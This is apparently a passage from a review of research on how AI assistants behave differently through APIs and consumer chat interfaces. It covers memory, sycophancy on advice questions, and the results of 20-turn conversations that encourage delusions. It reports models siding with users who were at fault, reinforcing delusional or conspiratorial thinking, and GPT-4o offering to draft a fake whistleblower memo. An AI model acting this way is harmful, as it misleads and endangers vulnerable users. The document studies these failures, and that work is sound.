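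Some of the variation probably came from participants not following the instructions. The researchers examined a random sample of 50 links to ChatGPT conversations. Fifteen didn't work and three led to a different question. Of the remaining 32, four (12.5%) contained earlier messages, although participants were supposed to start a new chat each time. With so small a sample, the true rate could be from about 5% to 28%.

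The choice of questions limits the MMLU result most. To avoid trivial questions, the researchers picked ones whose answers already varied in the API, and they kept the survey to 13 prompts because pilot participants had dropped out of longer versions. Two unstable questions show that a user's account can answer differently from the API, but not how often this happens on an ordinary test, where the model may answer most questions the same way every time.

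### A 2024 comparison with the full history

A year earlier, *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) had compared a model using product memory with the same model given the full history. Its questions depend on facts that a simulated user mentions in passing. For example, he asks for help with car insurance rather than announcing that he has bought a car.

In the first half of August 2024, human testers held the conversations turn by turn in ChatGPT and in Coze, another assistant with memory, then asked the question in a new chat. The pilot used 97 questions with histories of three to six chats, or very roughly 11,000 tokens. For comparison, the researchers put the complete history into the prompt for GPT-4o.

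| System | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | GPT-4o | 91.8% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | 71.1% |
| Coze | GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7% |

(The 91.8% corresponds to 90 of 98 questions rather than to any whole number out of 97, so the full-history run may have included one more question. This hardly affects the comparison.)

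GPT-4o could answer nearly all the questions when it had the text, so ChatGPT's 34-point loss came mostly from what the product stored or supplied to the model. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats continued, while Coze often failed to record facts users mentioned indirectly.

Oddly, ChatGPT did better with the smaller model. The 13-question difference is only just larger than chance would easily explain, but it could be real, because the model decided what to save in that version of ChatGPT. Changing the model therefore changed the memory too, so a tester couldn't vary the two separately.

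These results are mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has redesigned ChatGPT's memory twice since. Including the full history in the prompt also doesn't always produce the best performance. On *LongMemEval*'s standard histories of about 115,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 64.0% of the questions correctly with everything in the prompt and 92.4% with only the relevant chats. With retrieval from histories of about 1.5 million tokens, it answered 72.0% correctly. A product with good retrieval could therefore do better than an API test that resends a very long history.

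No newer study seems to have repeated the comparison with consumer products. The closest is *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark that compares models given the full history with software that stores and retrieves memories. It includes more recent models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it tests memory software for developers, not the memory in ChatGPT or Claude. FORGETMENOT tested current products, but it measured how many planted details they recalled, not how far they fell short of a model given the full history.

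### Memory profiles and sycophancy

Memory can affect an assistant's character as well as its recall, including whether it tells people they are wrong. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using the chat histories of 38 American college students. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 messages each to a chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4.1 mini. The chatbot kept each student's whole history in a single conversation, which averaged about 34,000 tokens.

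The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in all ten. Another model, GPT-4o, classified an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered without context, with the student's actual conversation, and with a memory profile that a model extracted from that conversation. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

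| Model | Sycophantic without context | With own conversation | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are regression estimates that adjust for differences between students, so adding them to the first column gives only approximate rates. For Gemini, the result is about 75%.

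The profiles and conversations came from the same students and the same chats, but the profile raised Gemini's sycophancy far more than the conversation did, while only the conversation had a clear effect on Llama. Llama's figures deserve some caution because the researchers excluded the 38% of students' conversations with which it produced gibberish. An API test with the full history would have missed most of the effect that a profile has on Gemini or Claude. A tester can't choose the worse form of memory in advance because it depends on the model.

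The profile may not be the only cause. Jain and colleagues supplied it together with an instruction to personalize the answer, and they suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. The 75-word limit on answers could also have contributed, because a model that uses 30 words on the user's circumstances has less room for criticism. A tester could separate the effects of the profile and the instruction by supplying the profile without the instruction, and the instruction with an empty profile. *HUSH-Bench* (2026), which tests how models handle sensitive facts from a user's past, takes a similar approach. Its main runs supply memories without any rule about using them, and it examines the effect of instructions separately.

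Experiments also need to control for the length of the context. When Jain and colleagues replaced the student's conversation with unrelated factual chats of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 mini, the increase was at least as large as with the students' own chats. Researchers who compared only an empty context with a personal history would have attributed this increase to personalization.

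The researchers also tested whether models adapt political explanations to the user's views by having students rate how closely explanations by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini matched their own opinions. Adding the conversation made no significant difference overall, but the match was closer when the model could infer the student's politics from it. The effect would therefore be small for students who had discussed only statistics homework, even if their histories were long.

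These results concern models from 2025. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, which may mean that newer models are less susceptible, but memory could still have affected ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. Jain and colleagues could not test the products' own memory because the API doesn't expose it, and they note that commercial methods may be more sophisticated than the profiles they used.

### A memory system modeled on the products

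Researchers can try to get closer to the deployed products by copying what is known about them. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, a study of mental-health support. They turned the donated chat histories of 22 people into 1,584 simulated users with different ways of talking, then ran 14,256 simulations with the open model Gemma 4, each 60 chats long. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through.

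The researchers based the assistant's memory on published reconstructions, including those by Gupta and Willison, and on technical reports about open models. The memory held facts about the user, sorted by topic, and dated summaries of recent chats. The model could add or remove facts after each chat. All of this had to fit into 6,144 tokens, with up to 800 for facts and 2,500 for summaries. When space ran out, the system dropped the oldest summaries first. The researchers also saved the exact memory text for every chat, which outside testers of ChatGPT lack.

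They found that 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature in chats about a crisis, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same simulations. Urging long-term therapy on someone who still needs help getting through the evening would be an example of premature advice.

Min and colleagues describe their memory as a research system, not a "validated equivalent of any particular consumer-facing deployment." They also compared it with GPT-5.4 mini connected to a separate database. With similar numbers of stored memories, GPT-5.4 mini made 56 recommendations and Gemma made 13. But each was run only once, with a single simulated user, and the setups differed in both model and memory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the memory. Connecting GPT-5.4 mini to a database also doesn't reproduce ChatGPT's memory.

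The caution is also justified because the reconstructions they used describe ChatGPT as it was in 2025, so even a perfect copy would now be out of date.

The finding about premature advice doesn't depend on the simulations being equivalent to ChatGPT, because it comes from comparing two parts of the same simulations. But the role of memory is unclear. All the simulations used the memory system, and the same model might have given premature advice without it.

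### Testing several policies and reporting the range

Since outsiders don't know which memory policy a product uses, they can test several and report how much the results vary. Some benchmarks already have suitable designs. *MemUse* (2026) runs the same models under seven memory conditions and uses the same judge for all of them. *MemAudit* compares five memory systems while keeping the tasks, the simulated users and the assistant's other software the same.

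Suppose a tester writes 400 long conversations like that of the man whose assistant warned him early on not to lend his brother-in-law more money. Each has 200 turns and ends with a question about another loan. The tester sends the final question to one fixed model under six policies and counts how often the answer advises against lending. The results are invented:

| Policy | Advises against the loan |
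|---|---|
| Final question only | 70% |
| Full history | 90% |
| Truncation to the last 106 turns | 74% |
| Summary of turns 1–100, then the rest | 84% |
| Five retrieved turns, then turns 100–200 | 86% |
| Short user profile and the final question | 65% |

In the notation used for the gap between test and product, where $b(c, m)$ is the average behavior of model $m$ with context $c$, the tester reports

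$$\left[\min_{k} b(c_k, m),\; \max_{k} b(c_k, m)\right] = [65\%, 90\%],$$

with $c_k$ standing for the contexts that policy $k$ produces. A paper that reported only the full-history result of 90% would give a much more favorable impression. If all six policies had produced between 87% and 90%, the tester could argue that the choice among them hardly matters for this behavior. Here it matters a lot, and the table suggests why: the rate is lowest where the early warning is missing.

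The tester should publish the whole table, because the two extremes alone are sensitive to chance. If all six policies had a true rate of 80% and the tester used only 50 conversations per policy, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by about 14 points through random variation alone. With 400, the expected difference is about 5 points. (Both figures treat the six results as independent.)

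The tester should also vary the settings within each policy, especially the size of the context window. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-term conversations, coverage of the messages needed for an answer rose from 10.9% with an 8,000-token budget to 45.3% with 128,000 tokens and 100% with a million. Questions that don't need old messages would hide such differences, and *RealCompanion* finds that memory is needed far less often than the design of most benchmarks implies. The tester should therefore report results for everyday questions separately from results for questions that depend on the history.

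It also helps to save the text that each policy produces and reuse it. *HUSH-Bench* generates its retrieval results once and gives the same text to every model, so differences between models can't come from different searches. *MemUse* uses the same retrieved memories for a natural reply and for direct questions about the user. If the model can answer "Did I lend him money before?" but ignores the earlier loan in its advice, the information was available and the model failed to use it.

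The product's rate may still fall outside the range, because products combine policies. If ChatGPT applied only one of the six policies to each user, with the same model and similar conversations, its average would fall between 65% and 90%, apart from random error. But it might supply a profile that describes the man as generous, an instruction to personalize, and a truncated conversation that omits the warning. The rate could then fall to 55%, although no single policy in the table goes below 65%. A safety summary or a cautious system prompt could push it above 90%.

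The profiles in Jain and colleagues' study suggest that a policy's wording also matters. Two profiles with the same facts could give different results if one came with an instruction to personalize. All six rates may change if the app runs a different version of the model.

The 400 prepared conversations are the same under every policy, so they also leave out the way memory and conversation affect each other. In a real product, memory shapes each reply, the reply shapes what the user writes next, and that affects what the product remembers. *MemAudit* lets its conversations develop this way, so they can diverge between memory systems even though the tasks are identical. For example, a man whose assistant forgets the warning by turn 120 may have a much friendlier conversation about the restaurant from then on.

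A small test in the app can show whether the range is too narrow. The tester could hold 50 of the conversations on separate accounts and ask the final question in each. If 40% of the answers advised against the loan, the six policies or the API model would differ from the app in some important way. A result of 74% would be compatible with the range but wouldn't identify the policy, because it matches the table's figure for truncation but a profile combined with good retrieval might produce it too.

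## The Stanford comparison of APIs and chat interfaces with memory switched off

In September 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford published a comparison of APIs and chat interfaces with memory switched off. They sent the same test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both, and the chat interfaces scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average.

### The same questions within seconds

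The researchers tested seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking settings. All three developers have since released newer models.

The comparison used nine benchmarks. Six are established tests of subjects such as school science, arithmetic and common sense, cut from 28,659 questions to 858. Current models answer most of these correctly through the API, so a drop in accuracy in the chat interface is easy to notice. The other three are BBQ (200 questions that check for social stereotypes), AA-Omniscience (200 expert-level factual questions) and AITA (100 pairs of posts about personal conflicts, used to test for sycophancy). In each AITA pair, one post is by someone a Reddit forum judged not to be at fault, and the other retells the conflict from the opposing side. Siding with both posters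 counts as sycophantic, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model avoids this.

Each system received every question five times through the API and five times through the interface between March 6 and May 24, 2026, which produced about 102,000 answers. The researchers' software waited until all the browser windows and API sessions were ready and then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only one side. The researchers used new accounts on paid plans, with fresh browser profiles and memory and chat history turned off. They also disabled web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so in every Gemini prompt, including those sent through the API, they asked it not to search.

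The paper's main text says each question went into a new chat, but an appendix says the 200 BBQ questions ran in one session, with the earlier ones still in the context. Sharing a session probably made little difference, because the scores for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.3 Instant changed by less than a point when the researchers sent the questions separately.

### Lower scores and a different order

All seven systems did worse in the chat interface than through the API. The gap in the table is the API's accuracy minus the interface's, and the last two columns show how often repeated runs agreed.

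| System | Accuracy gap (points) | Agreement, API | Agreement, interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

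Some individual differences are much larger than the averages. Claude Haiku avoided sycophancy in 72.6% of the AITA pairs through the API but in only 44.2% through the interface, a gap of 28.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 19 points lower through the interface on the same test, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande, which asks the model to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two options.

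The average gap was about 12 points on AITA and about 2.4 points on the other eight benchmarks, so AITA contributes a lot to the overall result. An API test would therefore be a fairly good guide to how well these interfaces answer exam questions, but a much worse guide to how readily they take the user's side.

Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference. The chat interface did better than the API in two of these, both with GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT. One was on BBQ and the other on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

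The order of the systems changed too. The rank correlation between the API and interface rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. On WinoGrande, for example, Claude Sonnet beat Claude Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 in the interface. Some of this reordering is probably chance. The correlation was lowest, at 0.07, on the arithmetic problems, where all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores were much further apart. Comparing two separate sets of API runs would show how much reordering to expect from chance.

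The researchers also write that switching to the interface can degrade performance as much as going back a full model version. They base this on GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose gap between the API and the interface is 5.0 points if every benchmark counts equally. Through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points. This average shows how much two versions can differ, but it doesn't measure how much performance drops when going back a version, because it ignores the direction of the differences. The newer model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks.

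### Agreement between repeated runs

Answers were also less consistent in the interface. The researchers compared every pair of runs on each question and counted how often both were right or both were wrong. Five runs make ten pairs. If $k$ of the five answers are correct, the agreement is

$$A = \frac{\binom{k}{2} + \binom{5-k}{2}}{10}.$$

When four of the five answers are correct, they form six agreeing pairs and the wrong answer forms four disagreeing pairs, so agreement is 60%. When three are correct, agreement falls to 40%.

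On average, agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the interface. This small gap may reflect a larger difference in how many questions were unstable. If every unstable question had a four-to-one split, about 8% of questions would be unstable through the API and 13% in the interface.

The measure is based only on whether each answer is correct, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. These percentages could therefore understate how often a model changes its answers.

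### Trying to reproduce the interface through the API

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the interface. For five of the seven systems, they added system prompts that circulate publicly and supposedly come from the products. This lowered the API's agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%. But the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

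These two figures average the size of the gaps regardless of direction, which is one reason they are larger than 3.4. There seems to be another reason, because averaging the 45 gaps in the paper's appendix the same way gives only 3.8 points without the system prompts and 4.2 with them. The published figures may average over something smaller than a whole benchmark. The prompts didn't close the gap by either calculation.

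They did change the answers, though, sometimes by a lot. This table shows the share of AITA pairs without sycophancy:

| System | API | API with system prompt | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

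The circulated system prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking's API score to within about two points of its interface score. Gemini's prompt moved its API score past the interface score, and Claude Opus's moved its score further away. Adding a plausible system prompt can therefore make an API test less representative of the product. The real system prompts could still be a major cause of the gap, since they may differ from the circulated ones.

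The researchers also varied how randomly the models chose their words and how much they reasoned. They tested four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, for which the average gap was 2.4 points. Randomness had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight comparisons, and the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight. These settings could still matter more on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest.

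### Whether both sides ran the same model

The most serious objection to the study is that the interface and the API may have run different versions of a model, because the researchers could match them only by name. They looked for signs of a mismatch by comparing three accounts per developer on BBQ. The differences between accounts weren't statistically significant, although ChatGPT's scores ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%. This is some evidence that developers weren't giving accounts noticeably different models, but all the accounts could have received the same version while the API ran another.

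The account check also left out GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had the strangest result. Its agreement on WinoGrande was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the interface, and the accuracy gap varied widely between the five runs. The researchers collected these answers on March 8, three days after the date in the API model's name. ChatGPT may still have been switching some requests between models or settings then, but the published data aren't enough to confirm this.

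How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If someone wants to use an API score to predict how ChatGPT will answer, a different model version is another reason the prediction could fail. But if they want to attribute the gap to the system prompt or some other product feature, they first need to know that the model was the same.

The API baseline also depends on which API is used. OpenAI has two main APIs for requesting text, the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API. The post *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes a model that AI safety researchers had trained further to write ungrammatically. The model made grammatical errors in almost 90% of its answers through Chat Completions but in only 10% through Responses.

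The researchers suspect that the two APIs put different hidden markers around the text, and that the model had learned to associate its bad grammar with the older ones, but they couldn't verify this. They also suspected that the problem was limited to models with such extra training, but a commenter reported that the ordinary GPT-4o mini also responded very differently to the same prompt depending on the API. Testers should therefore report both the model's name and the API they used.

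### Other comparisons

Other studies have found differences between APIs and interfaces, but they don't always agree on the direction. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT without logging in, which excludes account memory. With web search off, the interface scored 2.8 points lower than the API on BBQ, whereas the Stanford researchers had found it 2.5 points higher for the same model. The two studies used different samples of questions, and ChatGPT may treat a logged-out visitor differently from one with a business account.

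Web search also changed which did better on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. The chat interface was 2.6 points less accurate than the API when search was off and 3.8 points more accurate when it was on. The Stanford study turned search off where it could, so its results may not predict which does better with search on.

Encarnación and colleagues also checked how much of the disagreement was due to randomness. On BBQ without search, two API answers to the same question differed 8.9% of the time, two interface answers differed 10% of the time, and an API answer and an interface answer differed 13% of the time. Most of that 13% would therefore have occurred without any change of interface.

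The results for sycophancy conflict more sharply. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of posts from the same collection as AITA. ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 sided with both posters in a pair 24.2 points more often in the interface than through the API. In the Stanford study, it did so 3 points less often in the interface, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

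Chance alone is unlikely to explain a disagreement of 27 points. Differences in scoring may explain part of it. Klem and Peters required a bare verdict on whether the poster was at fault, while the Stanford researchers took the verdict from the opening of the response and also accepted "everyone is at fault," which never counts as sycophantic. ChatGPT may also have changed between the two studies.

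Klem and Peters found that various kinds of sycophancy were more common overall in the chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini than through their APIs. DeepSeek was an exception, siding with both posters in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43% in the interface. No single correction, such as adding ten points to an API result, would work for all of these products.

Evidence on moderation, meaning how much an assistant withholds or softens on sensitive subjects, is weaker. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025 and concluded that the interfaces were consistently more restrictive. They had several judges compare the two responses to each prompt:

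| Judge | Gemini: interface more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: interface more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All three sets of ratings lean the same way, but only Claude's showed a large difference. The human raters split six prompts to four for Gemini and three to one for ChatGPT, which could easily be chance. Even a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would come up about one time in eight if neither the API nor the interface were more restrictive. A separate classifier reversed the result for Gemini, labeling 89% of API responses and 78% of interface responses as moderated.

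The prompts also differed slightly. Lipphardt and colleagues told the models to act as experts at responding to statements, putting this instruction in the system prompt for the API and at the start of the user's message in the interface. A model may treat the two placements differently.

There is some evidence that differences persist in newer models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on psychological questionnaires. The models scored lower on hostility through the API than in the chat interface. A questionnaire measures how a model answers questions about itself, so this doesn't necessarily mean that users encounter more hostility.

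### What the gap says about memory

Memory was off throughout the Stanford study, so the study can't show how much memory changes an assistant's answers. OpenAI's safety summaries work even without memory, but they can't have affected most of the ChatGPT results, because OpenAI introduced them on May 14, after the researchers had collected all their ChatGPT answers except those on HellaSwag.

It is tempting to treat the 3.4 points as a minimum that memory could only increase. But memory could also offset the interface's other effects. If $G_{\text{off}}$ is the gap without memory and $M$ is the amount by which turning memory on lowers the interface's score, the gap with memory is

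$$G_{\text{on}} = G_{\text{off}} + M.$$

Suppose an assistant advises against a risky loan in 90% of API runs and 85% of interface runs with memory off. If memory supplies details of the user's debts and raises the interface's rate by 5 points to 90%, then $M$ is minus 5 points and the gap disappears. If memory instead supplies a profile of a confident, successful investor and lowers the rate by 10 points to 75%, the gap grows to 15 points. A study with memory off would measure a 5-point gap in both cases.

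$M$ has to come from the interface itself. In Jain and colleagues' API tests, a memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by 45 points. Adding this to the 19 points that Gemini 3 Flash Fast lost on AITA would be a mistake, even if the models and tests were the same, because a profile might have a different effect when combined with the interface's instructions.

Repeating the Stanford study with memory on wouldn't be enough to measure $M$ either, because its accounts were new and memory would have had little to add. Measuring $M$ requires accounts with realistic histories, each tested with memory on and off.

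### How many answers a comparison needs

Small effects require a lot of answers. Suppose a tester wants to detect a rise in sycophancy from 50% with memory off to 55% with memory on. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers per condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45\right]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560.$$

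The Stanford researchers limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the products' bot detection. At that rate, collecting 1,560 answers takes about 31 hours for each condition, or 62 for both. An API test could collect the same number much faster, which is one reason researchers prefer it.

With memory on, answers from the same account aren't independent. If the tester asks ten questions per account and those answers have a correlation of 0.2, they need 2.8 times as many answers as they would if the answers were independent. That comes to about 4,370 answers from 437 accounts for each condition, or 87 hours at the Stanford rate.

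Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions per benchmark, a minimum that they say doesn't guarantee enough power for every comparison. They were looking for a larger effect, roughly a change from 50% to 60%, but the differences they found without search were under 3 points. Their number also fits a comparison between one sample and a known rate, while comparing two independent samples would require about 390 answers in each.

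Asking each account the same question with memory on and off is more efficient. If turning memory on makes 10% of the answers sycophantic and stops another 5% from being sycophantic, the net change is again 5 points, but about 470 accounts with one question each would be enough. That is 940 answers, or 19 hours. The tester should randomize which condition comes first and keep the first answer out of the account's history, since the assistant might otherwise draw on it for the second.

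## The Princeton study of 20-turn conversations in ChatGPT and its API

The Stanford researchers mostly asked single questions, which can't show how an assistant behaves as a conversation develops. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared 20-turn conversations on the ChatGPT website with ones through the API, to see how readily ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API, though the evidence is weak.

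### Fourteen conversations in each condition

The Princeton-led team took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark that runs entirely through APIs. In five of them, the user seems to be entering a manic or psychotic state. One of these users has slept two hours and thinks the elevators stop at whichever floor they have in mind. Five other messages are about conspiracies, such as staged UFO disclosures. The remaining four are more open-ended. In one, the user asks the assistant whether being shut down feels like anything to it.

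Each message opened one conversation with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5 Instant, both on the website and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 answers. Kimi K2, an open model, played the user, with instructions to be a trusting "seeker" who can be led into delusional thinking but doesn't start it, and to keep the conversation going whatever happens. On the website, student research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

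For the API, the researchers chose `chatgpt-4o-latest` and `gpt-5-chat-latest`, two endpoints (model names that software can call) meant to mirror ChatGPT. OpenAI described the second as pointing to "the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT" (a snapshot is a particular version of a model). An API test is most likely to match the product when it uses these endpoints. But the researchers note in an appendix that ChatGPT and the API could still differ in system prompts, tools, safety filters or additional training, even with the same underlying model.

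Two students graded every answer for four negative behaviors (delusion reinforcement, escalation, sycophancy and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to help). They rated each instance from 1 to 3 and could flag several in one answer. The score for a condition is the average total per answer,

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{14 \times 20}\sum_{c=1}^{14}\sum_{t=1}^{20} s_{t,c},$$

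where $s_{t,c}$ is the total strength in turn $t$ of conversation $c$, averaged over the two graders. A score of 6 could mean two strong instances per answer or six mild ones.

### Opposite gaps for the two models

| Average per answer | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
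| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's negative score was 1.7 times as high through the API as on the website, and its positive score was about one-eighth as high. Even on the website, in a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials, and then a fake internal denial to go with it.

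GPT-4o's score for referring users to help was 40 times as high on the website as in the API. The website score is fairly clearly higher, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the API score of 0.02 represents only about six points across 280 answers.

The standard errors that Kirgis and colleagues report show how much uncertainty remains with 14 conversations. If the conditions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's gap in negative behavior runs from about 1.4 to 9.2 points. GPT-5's score was 0.3 points higher on the website, with an interval from 1.2 points lower to 1.8 points higher, so the true difference could be in either direction. Detecting a gap that small with 80% probability would take about 680 conversations per condition, which would mean copying 13,600 messages by hand for the website alone. Detecting a gap the size of GPT-4o's would take about 16 conversations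 per condition.

Still, no single correction factor can convert API scores into website scores. On the website, GPT-4o's positive score was 8.2 times its API score. Multiplying GPT-5's API score by 8.2 gives a website score of about 42, which would require at least 14 separate positive behaviors in every answer. Its actual website score was 3.22. A single factor doesn't work even for one model, since GPT-4o's sycophancy was only slightly lower on the website than in the API, while its delusion reinforcement was almost halved.

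Testing through the API also exaggerated the difference between the models. GPT-5 showed 85% less negative behavior than GPT-4o through the API and 69% less on the website. The positive score rose 17-fold through the API but by only about a third on the website, which is within the margin of error. Someone who tested only through the API would have concluded that GPT-5 was far better at pushing back and directing people to help, but the website results provide little evidence of this.

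### Whether GPT-4o wrote all the website's answers

Ordinary memory is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the researchers used new accounts and temporary chats. OpenAI says temporary chats ran without memory in 2025, before it added personalized ones. Truncation is also unlikely, because the 20 turns would have to average 1,600 tokens each to fill even a 32,000-token window.

A better possible explanation is that another model wrote some of the website's "GPT-4o" answers. In late September 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, announced a test of safety routing in a post quoted by Willison (2025). ChatGPT could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model for individual messages when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. The researchers found no indication that this applied to GPT-4o in the API.

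The pattern across topics is consistent with routing. On the website, GPT-4o showed more positive than negative behavior in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, the kind most likely to trigger routing, but more negative than positive behavior in all five about conspiracies. One grader noted that a mania conversation with GPT-4o "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o." This isn't proof, because GPT-4o may have had a more cautious system prompt on the website. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, so a tester could have checked after each answer. However, the question would have become part of the conversation.

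If routing caused the gap, the website scores reflect what people got when they selected GPT-4o, but the API scores are a better measure of GPT-4o itself.

Excluding memory makes the comparison cleaner but less like the cases that prompted the study, in which people often returned to the same assistant many times. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes delusion reinforcement worse, but their design can't test this. A single 20-turn conversation also can't show what happens over several sessions in a day.

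### How a small difference grows

Kimi K2 responds to each answer, so two conversations with the same opening soon diverge. In one opening message, the user thinks the dryer finishes when they will it to. If the assistant suggests coincidence, the user's next message may be a little more doubtful. If it offers to schedule tasks for these special moments, the user may report more signs, giving the assistant a stranger message to answer.

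A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $d_1$ be the difference between two conversations' scores at the first turn, and suppose each exchange multiplies it by $g$. At turn $t$, the difference is

$$d_t = g^{\,t-1} d_1.$$

With $g = 1.15$, a difference of 0.1 points grows to 1.4 by turn 20. With $g = 0.85$, it shrinks to less than 0.01. Real conversations are less regular, and there is a practical limit to how delusional a single answer can be.

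On the website, the two models' scores for delusion reinforcement and escalation were close for the first few turns and far apart in the second half. GPT-4o's scores started much higher in the API than on the website, but the website scores caught up, and there was little difference after turn 15. According to a grader, GPT-4o spent the first five turns of one website conversation de-escalating and recommended professional help, then began to escalate rapidly around turn 7.

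Feedback could explain both patterns. It may have moved GPT-4o on the website from a cautious start to the level where the API version began, while having little effect on GPT-5.

The size of the gap therefore depends on how many turns the test runs. Delusion reinforcement and escalation account for 4.3 of the 5.3 points between GPT-4o's API and website scores. If the API and website stayed equal on these two measures after turn 20, the 4.3 points would shrink to an average of about 0.9 over 100 turns. A five-turn test would probably have found a larger gap than the one reported.

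Average scores also don't show when a behavior occurs. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same score for referring users to help, 0.81 and 0.85. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's timing seems much better for a user whose condition worsens during the conversation.

By turn 12, the website and the API are answering different conversations. A tester could separate the effect of this by sending the website's transcript up to that turn to the API and grading the next answer. With $b$ for the average score, $W$ and $A$ for the website and API systems, and $c_W$ and $c_A$ for their transcripts, the difference splits into

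$$\left[b(c_W, W) - b(c_W, A)\right] + \left[b(c_W, A) - b(c_A, A)\right].$$

The first part is the difference between the two systems' scores on the same transcript. The second is the effect of earlier differences between the conversations. Suppose the website scores 6 at turn 12 and the API scores 10, but the API scores only 7 when it continues the website's transcript. Then one of the four points comes from how the systems answer the same conversation, and the other three come from differences that built up over the earlier turns.

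### The graders and the simulated user

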